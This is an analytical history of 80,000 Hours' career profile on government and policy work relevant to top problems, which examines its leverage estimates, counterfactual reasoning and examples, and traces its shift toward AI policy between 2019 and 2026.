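# 80,000 Hours' career profile "Government and policy in an area relevant to a top problem"

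## 2011 to 2018: how 80,000 Hours came to recommend government work

"Government and policy in an area relevant to a top problem" is a career profile from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers in which they can do as much good as possible. A top problem is one that 80,000 Hours ranks highly because it is large, neglected and solvable, such as the risk of a catastrophic pandemic. In the profile's Spanish version, *Gobierno y Política en un Área Relevante para Un Problema de Primer Orden*, 80,000 Hours recommends that people specialise in an area connected to one of these problems, then take any job in government or politics where they can help improve policy on it. They can also build experience in a general policy job first and turn to a top problem later.

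80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Around 2010, that largely meant giving to charity. Benjamin Todd, then an Oxford undergraduate, joined after hearing the philosopher Toby Ord argue that the best charities do far more good with a donation than others do. Todd and William MacAskill then found they were both planning a talk on how the same reasoning might apply to choosing a career, and they gave it together in early 2011. A little over twenty people came, and Todd recalled in a podcast interview that about six of them later made big changes to their careers (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours*, 2020).

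The two founded the organisation that July, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site. They first called it High Impact Careers. The later name refers to the number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The advice is free to readers and funded by donors. In notes to its annual review of December 2018, 80,000 Hours described its audience as talented graduates aged 20 to 40. 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide*, from April 2022, describes the audience more narrowly as people with degrees, in rich and mostly English-speaking countries, who want doing good to be the main focus of their careers. Its recommendation of government work is therefore aimed at people who already have many options.

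### How 80,000 Hours compares careers

Under this method, 80,000 Hours asks how pressing a problem the person would work on, how effective a solution they would pursue, how much leverage the job would give them, and how well they would fit it. Leverage means the money, labour or authority that the person could direct at the problem. Personal fit means how well they are likely to do in that job.

The *Starter guide* uses Greg Lewis, a British doctor, as its example. Lewis estimates that a typical doctor in a rich country such as Britain gives patients a few hundred extra years of healthy life over a career, about equal to saving several lives. That is a lot compared with most jobs, but each doctor can treat only so many patients, and rich countries already spend heavily on health. Lewis switched to public health to research government policy on preventing catastrophic pandemics. That problem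 is more neglected, and a better policy can make the work of thousands of doctors more efficient. Medical training presumably also makes Lewis a better fit for this research.

80,000 Hours multiplies the four factors together, so a bad fit can cancel out a great deal of leverage. Suppose a policy job offers ten times the leverage of a clinical one, but a certain doctor would be only a fifth as good at it. If everything else is equal, the move would still double that doctor's impact, though it would halve it if the doctor were only a twentieth as good. Nobody can measure these quantities with much precision, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the line between an effective solution and leverage is blurry, so the product is probably best read as a checklist with a warning about fit.

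Career capital and counterfactual impact also complicate the comparison. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs attainable. A job that does little good this year may be worth taking if it leads to one that does a lot. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. A civil servant who drafts a good regulation has little counterfactual impact if the next candidate would have drafted the same one.

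### Away from earning to give

The early press coverage of 80,000 Hours, including a major BBC story, was about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The first half of the 2011 lecture was an argument that this could do more good than most jobs with an obvious social purpose. The second half was about options that might be better still, and Todd lists government jobs among them, along with research and advocacy. Todd also turned down an offer from a finance firm to work on 80,000 Hours instead, reasoning that getting even one other person a year into a high-impact career would achieve more than a single career could.

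80,000 Hours had the idea of government work from the beginning, but no settled view of how good it was. *In which career can you make the most difference?*, an early ranking of sixteen careers, followed about two years of research and coaching sessions with more than 100 people. It placed UK party politics third, behind technology entrepreneurship and consulting, and policy-oriented civil service fourteenth, ahead of only law and marketing.

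The gap between those two places is partly due to the scoring. 80,000 Hours scored each career out of five on career capital, direct contribution, donations and advocacy, and counted career capital three times. The civil service got only two points for career capital. If all four scores had counted equally, the civil service would have tied with journalism for tenth place, and party politics would have risen to second. 80,000 Hours called the scores informed judgement calls and expected them to change. It also said it did not know how much better its readers would be in politics than the people who already go into it, a doubt about counterfactual impact that applies to most government work.

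In a July post, 80,000 Hours (2015) said it was a misconception that the organisation focused exclusively or mainly on earning to give, and that the share of people for whom it thought this was the best option had fallen over time. MacAskill had asked the staff what portion of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The median answer was 15%, which was also MacAskill's answer, while Todd's was 20%.

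It was a straw poll of a small team, as the post said, and it did not persuade everyone. Hurford replied in August, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, that the right figure for the movement was closer to 50%, and might be as high as 80%, partly because its organisations needed more donors for every member of staff. Calling the old image a misconception was also a little generous to 80,000 Hours, which had built its first lecture around earning to give. Still, there was a real change of direction, which the EA Forum dates to about 2015 and describes as a move towards direct work (working on a problem oneself instead of paying others to), especially research, advocacy and policy.

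Habiba Islam's career followed the same path. She heard the 2011 lecture as a student and pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000. She trained as a barrister, became a consultant at the professional services firm PwC and kept the pledge. In 2018 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours each encouraged her to apply for a job running the administration of two research institutes at Oxford, and she took it.

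### The complaint about politics, and an insider's answer

*Effective altruism's political blind spot* (Clough, 2015), published in the *Boston Review* in the same month as MacAskill's post, argued that effective altruism judged charities too narrowly. The movement relied on randomised controlled trials, which compare people who receive some help with similar people who do not. Such a trial can show that a charity's clinic improves health but miss its effect on the institutions around it. Emily Clough argued that charities working alongside state services can weaken the pressure on the government to provide those services properly, and may leave the most disadvantaged people with less. She wanted a broader range of evidence, and support for advocacy groups that hold states to account.

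Effective Altruism Concepts' *Improving policy*, a page on a reference site about the movement's ideas, cites Clough's article as an example of one of the main criticisms of effective altruism, that it had paid too little attention to political advocacy. The later advice on government careers is hard to read as an answer to Clough, though. She wrote about how aid affects the relation between poor citizens and their states, and her remedy was pressure from outside government. An effective altruist who takes a job in a Washington agency does not address that problem.

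A more likely reason for the growing interest in government is that 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems had changed. By 2016 it was scoring problems on a scale where two extra points meant ten times as much promise. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that risks from AI scored highest, at over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. A gap that large reflects the assumptions behind the scores as much as real differences between the problems. But the ranking does affect which careers look useful, because a donor can buy malaria nets without involving a government, while decisions about weapons or the control of a dangerous technology are mostly for governments.

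In June 2017, Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, made this case to an audience of effective altruists (Matheny 2017). Matheny had worked on infectious diseases until 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch, and then moved to defences against engineered viruses. Matheny thought that others were better at the research itself and that joining the government was a way to get them money.

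Matheny mainly argued in the talk that fairly junior officials influence very large sums. He pointed to the White House budget office and the staff of the congressional committees that approve spending, and calculated that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation. IARPA's programme managers, often in their thirties, got budgets of several tens of millions of dollars and wide freedom to spend them. One of them, the biologist John Julias, had more than $50 million for a programme to screen DNA sequences for danger before anyone synthesises them. Matheny added that people need not stay for life, since a stint of two or five years could be enough.

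Matheny did not say where the 10% behind the billion-dollar figure came from. Someone could also affect a $10 billion decision without redirecting all $10 billion, and redirected money does not necessarily do good. Matheny allowed for some of this when discussing agency directors, saying that their spending might be only a tenth as effective as money given outside a bureaucracy but would still matter because there is so much of it. The calculation also leaves out who would have held the job otherwise. Matheny's best evidence on this point was a remark that government had trouble filling some junior posts with high potential impact, and that effective altruists were nowhere near filling them all. Someone who takes a post that would otherwise stay empty displaces nobody. However, Matheny was recruiting and ended the talk by asking for help.

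Matheny also told the audience to contact 80,000 Hours, which was preparing advice on government jobs. That October it published a career review, which is its term for an article assessing a single career. The review covered policy jobs in the British civil service (80,000 Hours, *New career review*, 2017).

### The August 2018 article

On 12 August 2018, 80,000 Hours brought its scattered advice together in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*. In a summary for the EA Forum, it called the article one of the most important it would publish that year, and said it hoped that stating its views in one place would help readers catch up with how much those views had changed.

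The article has a process for drawing up a shortlist of careers, in six steps:

1. Choose the two to four global problems that seem most pressing.
2. Identify the main bottlenecks to progress on each.
3. Find careers that help relieve those bottlenecks.
4. Focus on the ones with the best personal fit.
5. Estimate the impact of the leading options in numbers.
6. Narrow the list down, or go back to the start if nothing suits.

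Government work can enter this process only at the third step. The process gives a reason to choose it only if policy is what limits progress on the chosen problem.

80,000 Hours then named five broad categories of work that it often recommended whatever the problem: research in relevant areas; government and policy relevant to top problem areas; work at effective nonprofits; applying an unusual strength to a needed niche; and "otherwise, earn to give". It did not say that the order of the first four meant anything. The word "otherwise" made earning to give, its headline recommendation seven years earlier, the option for people whom the other four did not suit.

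Separately, the article has a list of ten priority paths. These are specific careers that 80,000 Hours recommended most strongly, and most of them are hard to get into. AI policy and strategy came first in the list and technical research on AI safety second. The others were:

- grantmaking on top problems
- jobs in effective altruist organisations
- operations management in those organisations and in ones working on global catastrophic risks
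- research into global priorities
- strategy and research on biological risks
- becoming a China specialist
- quantitative trading in order to give
- research on the psychology of decision-making, and putting it into practice

AI policy is work on the laws, rules and government decisions that shape AI. AI governance also covers rules inside companies and between states.

80,000 Hours meant the categories to contain at least one good option for almost every graduate, but it called the priority paths "extremely competitive" and suggested that people test them if there was a chance of a good fit. Someone who advises a legislature on AI is in both the government category and a priority path, while someone who joins a transport ministry hoping to move to pandemic planning is only in the government category.

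The difference also shows in how 80,000 Hours counted its results in 2018. It recorded a plan change when a reader reported that its advice had altered their career plans and that they expected to do more good as a result. It then rated each change by its estimated counterfactual impact. Moving into a promising position on a priority path, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours, typically earned 100 points, compared with 10 for an entry-level policy job aimed at a pressing problem.

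Readers took the lists more literally than 80,000 Hours wanted. In the interview recorded in November 2019, the year 80,000 Hours also published *Working in US AI policy* (2019), Todd complained that people focused heavily on the rankings, which were only "ways to help you brainstorm". The warning also applies to the *Starter guide* of April 2022. The guide lists six career categories, including the newly added communication, and government comes first, under the full title "Government and policy in an area relevant to a top problem" and with a link to its own page. But only the priority paths are in rough order of impact, assuming a person would fit each equally well. Technical research on AI safety is first among them and long-term AI policy second. Biological risk also has a path, covering research, strategy and policy. Policy careers on most other global issues are further down the page,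 among the options that 80,000 Hours thought potentially high-impact but had not yet researched enough.

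## What the profile says and whether its argument holds

*Gobierno y Política en un Área Relevante*, the Spanish translation of the profile, opens with the claims that government is usually the most important force in dealing with pressing global problems, and that many government jobs seem to offer good contacts and a lot of influence for how hard they are to get. The rest is mostly practical advice, and 80,000 Hours makes the supporting argument in other articles. The translation links to a list of fifty policy ideas from April 2020, so it dates from that month or later. The *US government* page on 80,000 Hours' job board lists the profile by its English title.

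The first claim is the easier one to support. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimates that the world's governments spend about $23 trillion in a normal year, or 27% of the global economy. Effective altruists may have tens of billions, which governments spend in hours. But companies and international bodies sometimes matter as much, so government is not the main force on every problem. *Policy and political skills*, a later 80,000 Hours guide, describes governments and other powerful institutions as "often crucial forces", which is easier to defend.

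### Routes into policy work

80,000 Hours says readers can either specialise first or get general policy experience first. For specialists it suggests technology policy, security studies, international relations (especially between China and the West), and public health with a focus on pandemics and bioterrorism. Its example is Beth Cameron of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who worked on the White House's Ebola task force and advised the Pentagon on defence against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

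Either strategy can go wrong. 80,000 Hours warns that people can spend a long time at graduate school without learning much about the career they want or the problem they hope to work on. Generalists have to earn promotions by their institution's standards, perhaps for a decade or more, and by then they may no longer want to switch to working on pandemics.

The profile is mainly about the United States, because the federal government is large and has a lot of influence over the top problems. It describes four kinds of work there and notes that people often move between them. One is work in the executive branch, which includes the Department of Defense, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House. Administrations often fill senior posts in this branch from outside the career civil service, so someone who wants a senior post may do better to spend much of their career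 elsewhere.

Another is Congress, where staff can do a lot to shape legislation, particularly if they work for a committee that deals with a top problem. They can become senior surprisingly quickly, but the most prominent staffers tend to have graduate degrees, sometimes from the best law schools.

80,000 Hours was less keen on political campaigns. It doubted that campaign work was the best long-term option, but thought it could lead to an influential job if the candidate won. Running for office is a similar gamble. 80,000 Hours has since become more positive about electoral work. Its later career review, *US electoral politics*, calls it a great option for many people, but warns of low pay and low job security.

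People can also influence policy from outside government, at a think tank or a company, by drafting proposals, lobbying or drawing officials' attention to a subject. In technical fields, 80,000 Hours particularly recommends working at a leading company. It thinks journalists can be very influential, but sees no clear path from journalism to other policy jobs.

In Britain, party politics and the civil service are more separate careers than in the United States. The Ministry of Defence also has less power within the government than the Pentagon does, so jobs outside national security are relatively more influential. In both countries, people often start with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. Americans also commonly enter through law school, a master's in public policy or a business career.

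80,000 Hours thinks almost everyone should be able to find something suitable in this category. Think tanks need people who are more analytical, and political jobs need fairly good social skills. Some posts are intense and competitive, but many have reasonable hours and some are not hard to get. This breadth makes the second opening claim hard to test, because the posts that are easy to get may not be the influential ones.

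Some of 80,000 Hours' later advice implies that influential government jobs are often hard to reach. *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. It also places White House jobs among the hardest to get. The review covers only AI policy, but slow promotion is a problem in any field.

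### The leverage calculation

80,000 Hours often introduces government work with the story of Suzy Deuster, who wanted to be a public defender, a lawyer for people who cannot afford one. Deuster realised that she might help hundreds of people that way over a career, but thousands or even millions by changing policy. She went to work on criminal justice reform in the Executive Office of the President.

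80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* makes the same argument about money. Senior officials often oversee budgets of tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, so helping to spend one a couple of percent better would be worth millions. *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?*, also by 80,000 Hours, repeats the argument but describes the gain as millions of extra dollars for the programmes concerned. This clarification is useful because the value of the extra money depends on how valuable the programme is.

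80,000 Hours estimates how much money an ordinary official oversees by dividing a government's budget by the number of its staff. Its *Policy-oriented government jobs*, a review of careers in the British civil service, gives £2 million a year for each of about 419,000 civil servants. The figure is £6 million for each civil servant at graduate-scheme level or above, and £157 million for each of 5,100 senior civil servants. The American calculation uses the $1.7 trillion of federal spending that Congress sets each year, and comes to $700,000 per employee and $142 million per senior executive or political appointee.

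These are averages, and the same money appears in every row. The senior civil servants' shares already add up to the whole £800 billion budget, which is then divided again among the graduates. In a footnote to the American figures, 80,000 Hours admits to substantial double counting and guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates the influence of senior ones. Much of the British budget also goes on pensions, benefits and debt interest, over which hardly any official has discretion.

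80,000 Hours then guesses that an able official could get 1–10% more value out of a budget, which might be worth hundreds of thousands of pounds a year. For an official with a notional £6 million budget, that would be £60,000 to £600,000. 80,000 Hours based the percentages on what it called rough impressions from studying the area.

An official whom 80,000 Hours interviewed for the British review makes a more concrete example. She was reviewing a department's spending at the Treasury, and determined how £250 million was spent in her policy area. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that work like hers improves the spending by 2%. That is worth £5 million. But several discounts apply, and the numbers for these are invented too:

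- Only a quarter of the gain depends on who holds this post, because colleagues and superiors would have found the rest. That leaves £1.25 million.
- The person who would otherwise have had the post would have achieved 80% of that, or £1 million. That leaves £250,000.
- Someone at the start of a career has a one in five chance of ever reaching such a post. That leaves £50,000.

The result is a hundredth of the headline figure. It is still a good return on one piece of work, and an official may do many such pieces over a career. But someone earning to give in finance might donate £50,000 in a year, and could choose exactly where it went. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

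| Assumption changed | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| None | £50,000 |
| The person is certain to reach the post | £250,000 |
| The whole gain depends on who holds the post | £200,000 |
| Spending improves by 10% instead of 2% | £250,000 |
| The replacement would have achieved nothing | £250,000 |
| The replacement would have done equally well | £0 |
| The replacement would have done 20% better | −£50,000 |

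The assumption about the replacement matters most because it determines whether taking the job produces any gain at all. A bigger budget or better odds of promotion only increase the size of the effect, so they make the loss bigger if the replacement would have done better.

The share that depends on the postholder could also be close to zero, for instance if the minister settles every detail. Although nobody ever sees what the replacement would have done, a candidate can learn something in advance about how much depends on the postholder, and 80,000 Hours suggests asking people who know the team how closely the minister manages it.

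The odds of promotion are also uncertain. 80,000 Hours says that about 1 in 30 federal employees in Washington belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. Its own figures of 8,000 members and 370,000 employees give 1 in 46, and the higher share appears to include the 4,000 political appointees. Both figures measure the share of employees in senior posts at one moment, and a motivated graduate who stays for decades presumably has a better chance. 80,000 Hours estimates that reaching the lowest level of Britain's senior civil service takes about 15 years.

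### How much one official can change

British civil servants advise ministers and carry out their decisions, and ministers have to worry about voters and powerful interests. 80,000 Hours agrees that this leaves officials with little influence in many cases. But it argues that ministers have no time to manage everything, and quotes the political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes, who wrote that ministers do make policy but it "is not their main activity". By this account, officials have the most influence when a minister wants something to change but does not care enough to manage the details. They also have influence when the minister's goal is vague, or when small details have large effects.

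The first case in the British review fits this description well. After Labour won the 1997 election, Tony Blair made Alan Milburn a health minister and told him that the party had no health policy and that his job was to get one. Milburn met Graham Winyard, the deputy chief medical officer. By Winyard's account, that meeting was the origin of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which helps the National Health Service decide which treatments work and are worth their cost. However, Winyard was a senior official, and it helped that the new minister was looking for ideas. The account is also Winyard's own, and many other people must have helped to create NICE.

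The Treasury official is closer to the position of a typical reader, and 80,000 Hours calls her junior in its later guide. She persuaded senior civil servants at a time when ministers were scrutinising only larger sums. But 80,000 Hours says Treasury officials can usually influence larger budgets than people of the same rank in other departments. Her story, too, is about how the money was spent and does not establish that it was spent better.

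Frances Kelsey's case is better evidence because it allows a rough comparison with other countries. Kelsey, a pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960. A month later she was given her first drug to review, thalidomide, and insisted on more rigorous testing despite pressure from the manufacturer. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world, but only 17 in the United States. Other countries allowed it, so a typical reviewer might well have done the same, although American rules may also have helped. But Kelsey could hold up an application, a power few junior officials have, and her case provides no evidence about redirecting a budget.

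All three stories are also successes that somebody remembered. Officials whose good advice went nowhere do not usually end up in careers guides.

To get a broader picture, 80,000 Hours spoke to mid-level and senior federal employees. Most could give an example of a large positive effect, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours did not check these stories, and concluded only that such employees feel they can sometimes have a large influence. People asked for an example of their impact are likely to give their best one. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours reports that many civil servants do not feel they have much influence, which it attributes to many roles offering few opportunities for it.

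Accounts from Congress are more encouraging for junior staff. Ted Kennedy, a senator for decades, estimated that staff now do 95% of the detailed work of drafting bills and negotiating their final form. One junior staff member told 80,000 Hours that senior colleagues are often too busy managing the office to research policy, so they defer to junior staff who have the time. Elected members still decide which bills to support, but a staff member who chooses the wording can change what a law does.

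Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, described in more detail how someone without formal power gets things done. Kalil volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign in the summer of 1987, when there was little competition for places, and happened to know about international trade, on which the candidates disagreed. Dukakis lost, but people Kalil had worked for brought him into Bill Clinton's campaign in 1992, and he was working in the White House in his late twenties. In the interview *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said campaign work had "a lot of variance" and that he had been lucky several times.

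Kalil's method was to make it easy for other people to help. If he needed a cabinet member's support, he offered to draft the email for his boss to send. If he wanted a line in a presidential speech, he found out who was writing the speech and asked them to add the line. During the Ebola crisis, he knew the administration was about to ask for emergency money, and he got some of it for a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The project aimed to produce protection against new diseases much faster than ordinary vaccine development.

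These examples are a good answer to the idea that only elected politicians change anything. They are less relevant to a junior official in an ordinary department, who usually can't get people to come to a meeting as easily as someone who works for the president can.

Kalil's comparison of two research agencies is more useful on budgets. DARPA had $3.5 billion a year and ended each project after four years, so about a quarter of its budget, $875 million, was available for new projects every year. Its programme managers arrive with their own ideas for using that money. The National Science Foundation will keep funding physics indefinitely, and generally needs extra money to start something new. So an official's leverage depends heavily on how much of the budget is uncommitted and who can propose uses for it, and dividing the budget by the number of staff measures neither.

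80,000 Hours accepts that an official will not change the outcome most of the time. In the British review, it compares the job to voting, where one person rarely changes the result but has a large effect when they do. In its guide to working in US AI policy, it also concedes "a significant chance" of little social impact, but still recommends the path because the stakes are so high. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it needs some estimate of how often officials do change the outcome. Anecdotes cannot supply one, because there would be a few striking successes even if the average official achieved almost nothing.

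### Doing better than the replacement

80,000 Hours does address the problem of the replacement in its review of the British civil service. The review sets three conditions for the career to be among the best options: a good chance of getting an influential role, the opportunity to work on a pressing problem, and a clear "edge" over a typical civil servant. For someone who meets all three, 80,000 Hours thinks the civil service probably does more good than earning to give. These conditions are much narrower than the profile's advice to take any government or policy job that can help improve policy on a top problem, and they make the argument much more convincing.

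An official's edge over their replacement could be specialist knowledge, better use of evidence, or more attention to groups that policymakers neglect, such as future generations, people abroad and farmed animals. Attention to neglected groups seems the most plausible. The replacement is likely to be capable and hard-working too, but government mostly rewards officials for serving the minister and meeting targets, and rarely for noticing that a policy harms people who cannot vote. Two equally capable officials could therefore use the same discretion quite differently.

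This is open to a democratic objection, since voters chose the government but not the official. 80,000 Hours partly answers it by telling civil servants not to undermine the system. It argues that they are there to help ministers achieve their goals, and that they should not lie to a minister even when lying might produce a better outcome.

Specialist knowledge may be less of an advantage than it looks, at least in Britain. 80,000 Hours found that analysts there, such as statisticians and social researchers, tend to lack influence because generalists often decide the main parts of a policy and ask specialists for particular analyses. Economists seem to do better, especially at the Treasury. People can specialise in pandemics without joining an analytical profession, but the finding is still a reason to be careful with the profile's advice to specialise first.

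Even talented officials can make policy worse. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws on it in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was driving the increase. 80,000 Hours uses this to argue that government needs more thoughtful people, but the example is also a warning to those people that a sensible policy can easily miss its target. Mistakes in government are also harder to undo than mistakes in a think tank report.

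The risk grows with seniority. 80,000 Hours warns that people with a lot of leverage hear less disagreement and are more tempted to bend the rules to keep their position. It recommends that they keep a group of advisers from before they were powerful, who share their ideals, do not depend on them and are willing to criticise them.

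## 2019 to 2026: AI policy becomes the main recommendation

AI is one of several examples in the profile, and 80,000 Hours gives pandemics at least as much prominence. The profile features two people, Beth Cameron, whose field is biological threats, and Tom Kalil, whom 80,000 Hours presents as having helped launch national programmes on the internet, nanotechnology and brain research. It features neither of them for work on AI.

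AI comes up mainly in the advice on particular jobs. *Gobierno y Política en un Área Relevante* says that 80,000 Hours has no review of careers in the executive branch. It instead refers readers, including those interested in other problems such as pandemics, to an article on US AI policy that also makes a more general case for federal work. It recommends working at a leading company, especially for people interested in AI policy, because such a job can be the best preparation for related policy posts. It adds that company labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind were doing some of the best policy research on machine learning.

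### Room for hundreds of people

That article, *Working in US AI policy*, came out in 2019. 80,000 Hours said in its EA Forum announcement that it had spoken to three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers, among others. These people are well placed to explain how Washington works, but people who had left government in frustration might have been less encouraging.

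In its July 2023 revision, 80,000 Hours argued that there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in AI policy. It guessed that at least 20 senior offices would have a say over advanced AI, and that each should have someone who understands the subject. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, it would take about 200 entrants to put one in each office. 80,000 Hours accepted that each extra person would add less as the field filled up, but thought that point was a long way off.

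The estimate is about what the field could use. It is less encouraging for any one entrant, because on the same numbers 180 of the 200 would never reach a senior post. 80,000 Hours itself calls the path a "big, low-probability bet" and expects the typical person on it to have little social impact.

To make a difference, a senior official also has to be in the right part of government when an important decision comes up, and know what to do about it. If, for illustration, each of these had a one in two chance, only 5 of the 200 would make a difference. AI would also have to develop in a way that gives governments a real choice at some point, and countries would have to find cooperation difficult but not impossible. 80,000 Hours compares the treaty that successfully cut ozone-damaging chemicals with three decades of climate talks, during which emissions kept rising.

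80,000 Hours also says in the article that it does not know how much a concern for the long-term effects of AI would help someone make better decisions than the typical talented official who might otherwise hold the job. That is a large concession, because this concern is the main thing its readers would bring to the job. Its best answer may come from federal employees, who told it they had more often done good by stopping harmful policies than by starting excellent ones, because spotting a bad idea presumably takes less foresight than finding the best one.

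The article also gives an argument that does not depend on AI, so it supports the whole profile, which covers government work on any top problem. Government careers were "already a good default option", since someone who goes into national security to work on AI could move to biological weapons or to preventing a war between great powers.

### AI governance moves into first place

80,000 Hours published a full career review of AI governance in June 2023. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a condensed version on the EA Forum, divides the field into six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. It warns that not all of them necessarily had openings. It puts government first because the US federal government has jurisdiction over much of the AI industry and would probably be the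 most important player for the foreseeable future.

This was more confident than the older advice. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an earlier description of the same path, tells people to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research, and not to push for a specific proposal. Researchers had not yet worked out what the main questions were, and it was easy to make things worse by accident.

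By August 2024 there was much more AI policy to work on. Governments had held international summits on AI and restricted exports of AI hardware, President Biden had issued an executive order, and the European Union had passed its AI Act. That month, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) moved AI governance and policy from second to first on the list of career paths, swapping it with technical research on AI safety.

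Several of the reasons were about demand for people in AI policy. Jobs in AI governance were multiplying, governments seemed more willing to act, and companies were lobbying against rules meant to reduce risk. 80,000 Hours also thought technical solutions would not be enough, because someone has to make sure every company uses them. And rules can help with dangers that remain even if AI systems do what their makers want, such as a terrorist using one to design a pathogen, or a government using one to make its power permanent.

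The weakest reason is that many people with technical talent were choosing governance because they thought they could do more good there. Their judgment may be well informed, but people in a small field also influence each other, and 80,000 Hours influences many of them. If many talented people are moving into governance, each additional person may also add less. The growth in jobs is better evidence, provided employers were struggling to fill them.

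AI governance, the path the new ranking put first, includes jobs inside companies as well as in government, and 80,000 Hours cited the importance of the company jobs as one reason for the ranking. It also said technical research would still easily be the best option for many people suited to it.

80,000 Hours also changed its advice about AI companies. In the July 2023 revision, it generally preferred a policy job at a top AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington, because it thought the companies mattered more to AI in the short term and that moving from a company into government would be fairly easy. A year later, it warned of "a very real danger" that most jobs at the leading companies speed up AI before adequate safety measures are in place, though it thought safety, security and some governance jobs were much more likely to help. In *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess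 their work* (2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked everyone at these companies to consider whether they could do more good elsewhere. Anyone following the profile's current advice on industry jobs should probably read these warnings first.

### Where to work, and how soon

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to choosing between employers. It gives readers five heuristics. The first is to build career capital early, even in jobs unrelated to AI. The second is to start from the AI risks that worry them most and work backwards to the policies that might reduce them. The third is to look for places that have legal powers or can reliably influence those that do. The fourth is to prepare for policy windows, the short periods when a crisis or discovery makes new laws possible. The fifth is to choose work that suits them.

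Almost all of this would apply equally well to pandemics. The choice of institutions is more specific:

| Institution | Why it might matter for AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Can respond to a crisis within hours | Small staff, and political posts end with the administration |
| Federal departments | Control exports, test AI models and enforce rules | Slow hiring and cautious cultures |
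| Congress | Passes laws and sets budgets | Few bills pass on their own |
| State governments | Move faster, with less competition for jobs | Congress can often override them |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Supply ideas, and people for new administrations | Far from the actual decisions |

Including the states adds to the profile, which describes only federal routes in the United States. 80,000 Hours cites a September 2025 California law that protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies and requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes. It also notes that state legislatures have few technical experts, so one capable person can have unusual influence.

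The first heuristic is hard to combine with the fourth. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, and 80,000 Hours thinks this can be worthwhile for the contacts and the knowledge of how policy works. But it also advises people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years to focus on AI sooner, to choose a short or part-time master's degree over a law degree or doctorate, and to consider fellowships and congressional jobs.

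A window of three to five years from November 2025 closes between late 2028 and late 2030, which leaves little time to build a policy career. 80,000 Hours says a strong performer in Congress can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years, so someone who started at once could get there by late 2027 or 2028. Taking a two-year master's degree first would delay that to late 2029 or 2030, and a three-year law degree to late 2030 or 2031. Someone who began a six-year doctorate would still be a student when the window closed. These rough dates are for people who do well and find a job immediately.

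In 2023, 80,000 Hours was already advising against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, but it recommended getting a law degree or a relevant master's instead, so that people could start at a higher level. Two years later, a law degree seemed to take too long for anyone who expected decisions soon.

In a footnote to the guide, 80,000 Hours says that some career capital is still worth having unless a person is confident that AI will surpass people at most intellectual work by about 2027, and that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. According to 80,000 Hours' show notes, Benjamin Todd said on the podcast in May 2026 that a new graduate and a senior official have very different amounts of leverage, so they should time their work differently.

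That seems right, but it helps the official more than the graduate. Wiblin reports that many technical staff at AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, think it could become possible to hand AI research over entirely to AI in 2027, or if not then, in 2028 or 2029. If they are correct, even the fast route through Congress may be too slow for someone starting now. If progress takes longer, that person will benefit from the contacts and experience. A first job that teaches both policy and AI is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves a graduate badly placed to influence anything in the next year or two.

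### The 2026 review beside the profile

The old web address for 80,000 Hours' government category now opens *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 review. But *UK Government*, a page on the 80,000 Hours job board, still listed the profile by name in October 2026.

The profile is for someone who might work on any top problem and, with adjustments, in any country, while the review covers one problem and one national government. Most of the federal jobs the review describes require US citizenship. A British reader interested in pandemics would get much less from it.

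In the review, 80,000 Hours is also clearer about what government needs. It argues that carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one. Someone has to draft language that will survive a legal challenge, settle disputes between agencies and turn a law into rules that a regulator can enforce. This strengthens the case for working inside government, because a think tank can propose a policy but usually can't do this work.

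The review is also more selective about jobs than the profile. Its advice against starting low in the civil service has exceptions for people who are already fairly senior or have a lot of relevant outside experience. The profile's first example of an executive employer is the Department of Defense, but in the review 80,000 Hours mentions "significant potential for harm" there and says it has not recommended many of the department's jobs.

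A later review, *AI safety in national security*, is somewhat more favorable. 80,000 Hours argues that military spending influences what AI companies build, so an insider could push for safer models. But an insider could also lend legitimacy to a dangerous use of AI. Both seem possible in the same job, and an applicant may not be able to tell which is more likely.

### How well-meaning officials could do harm

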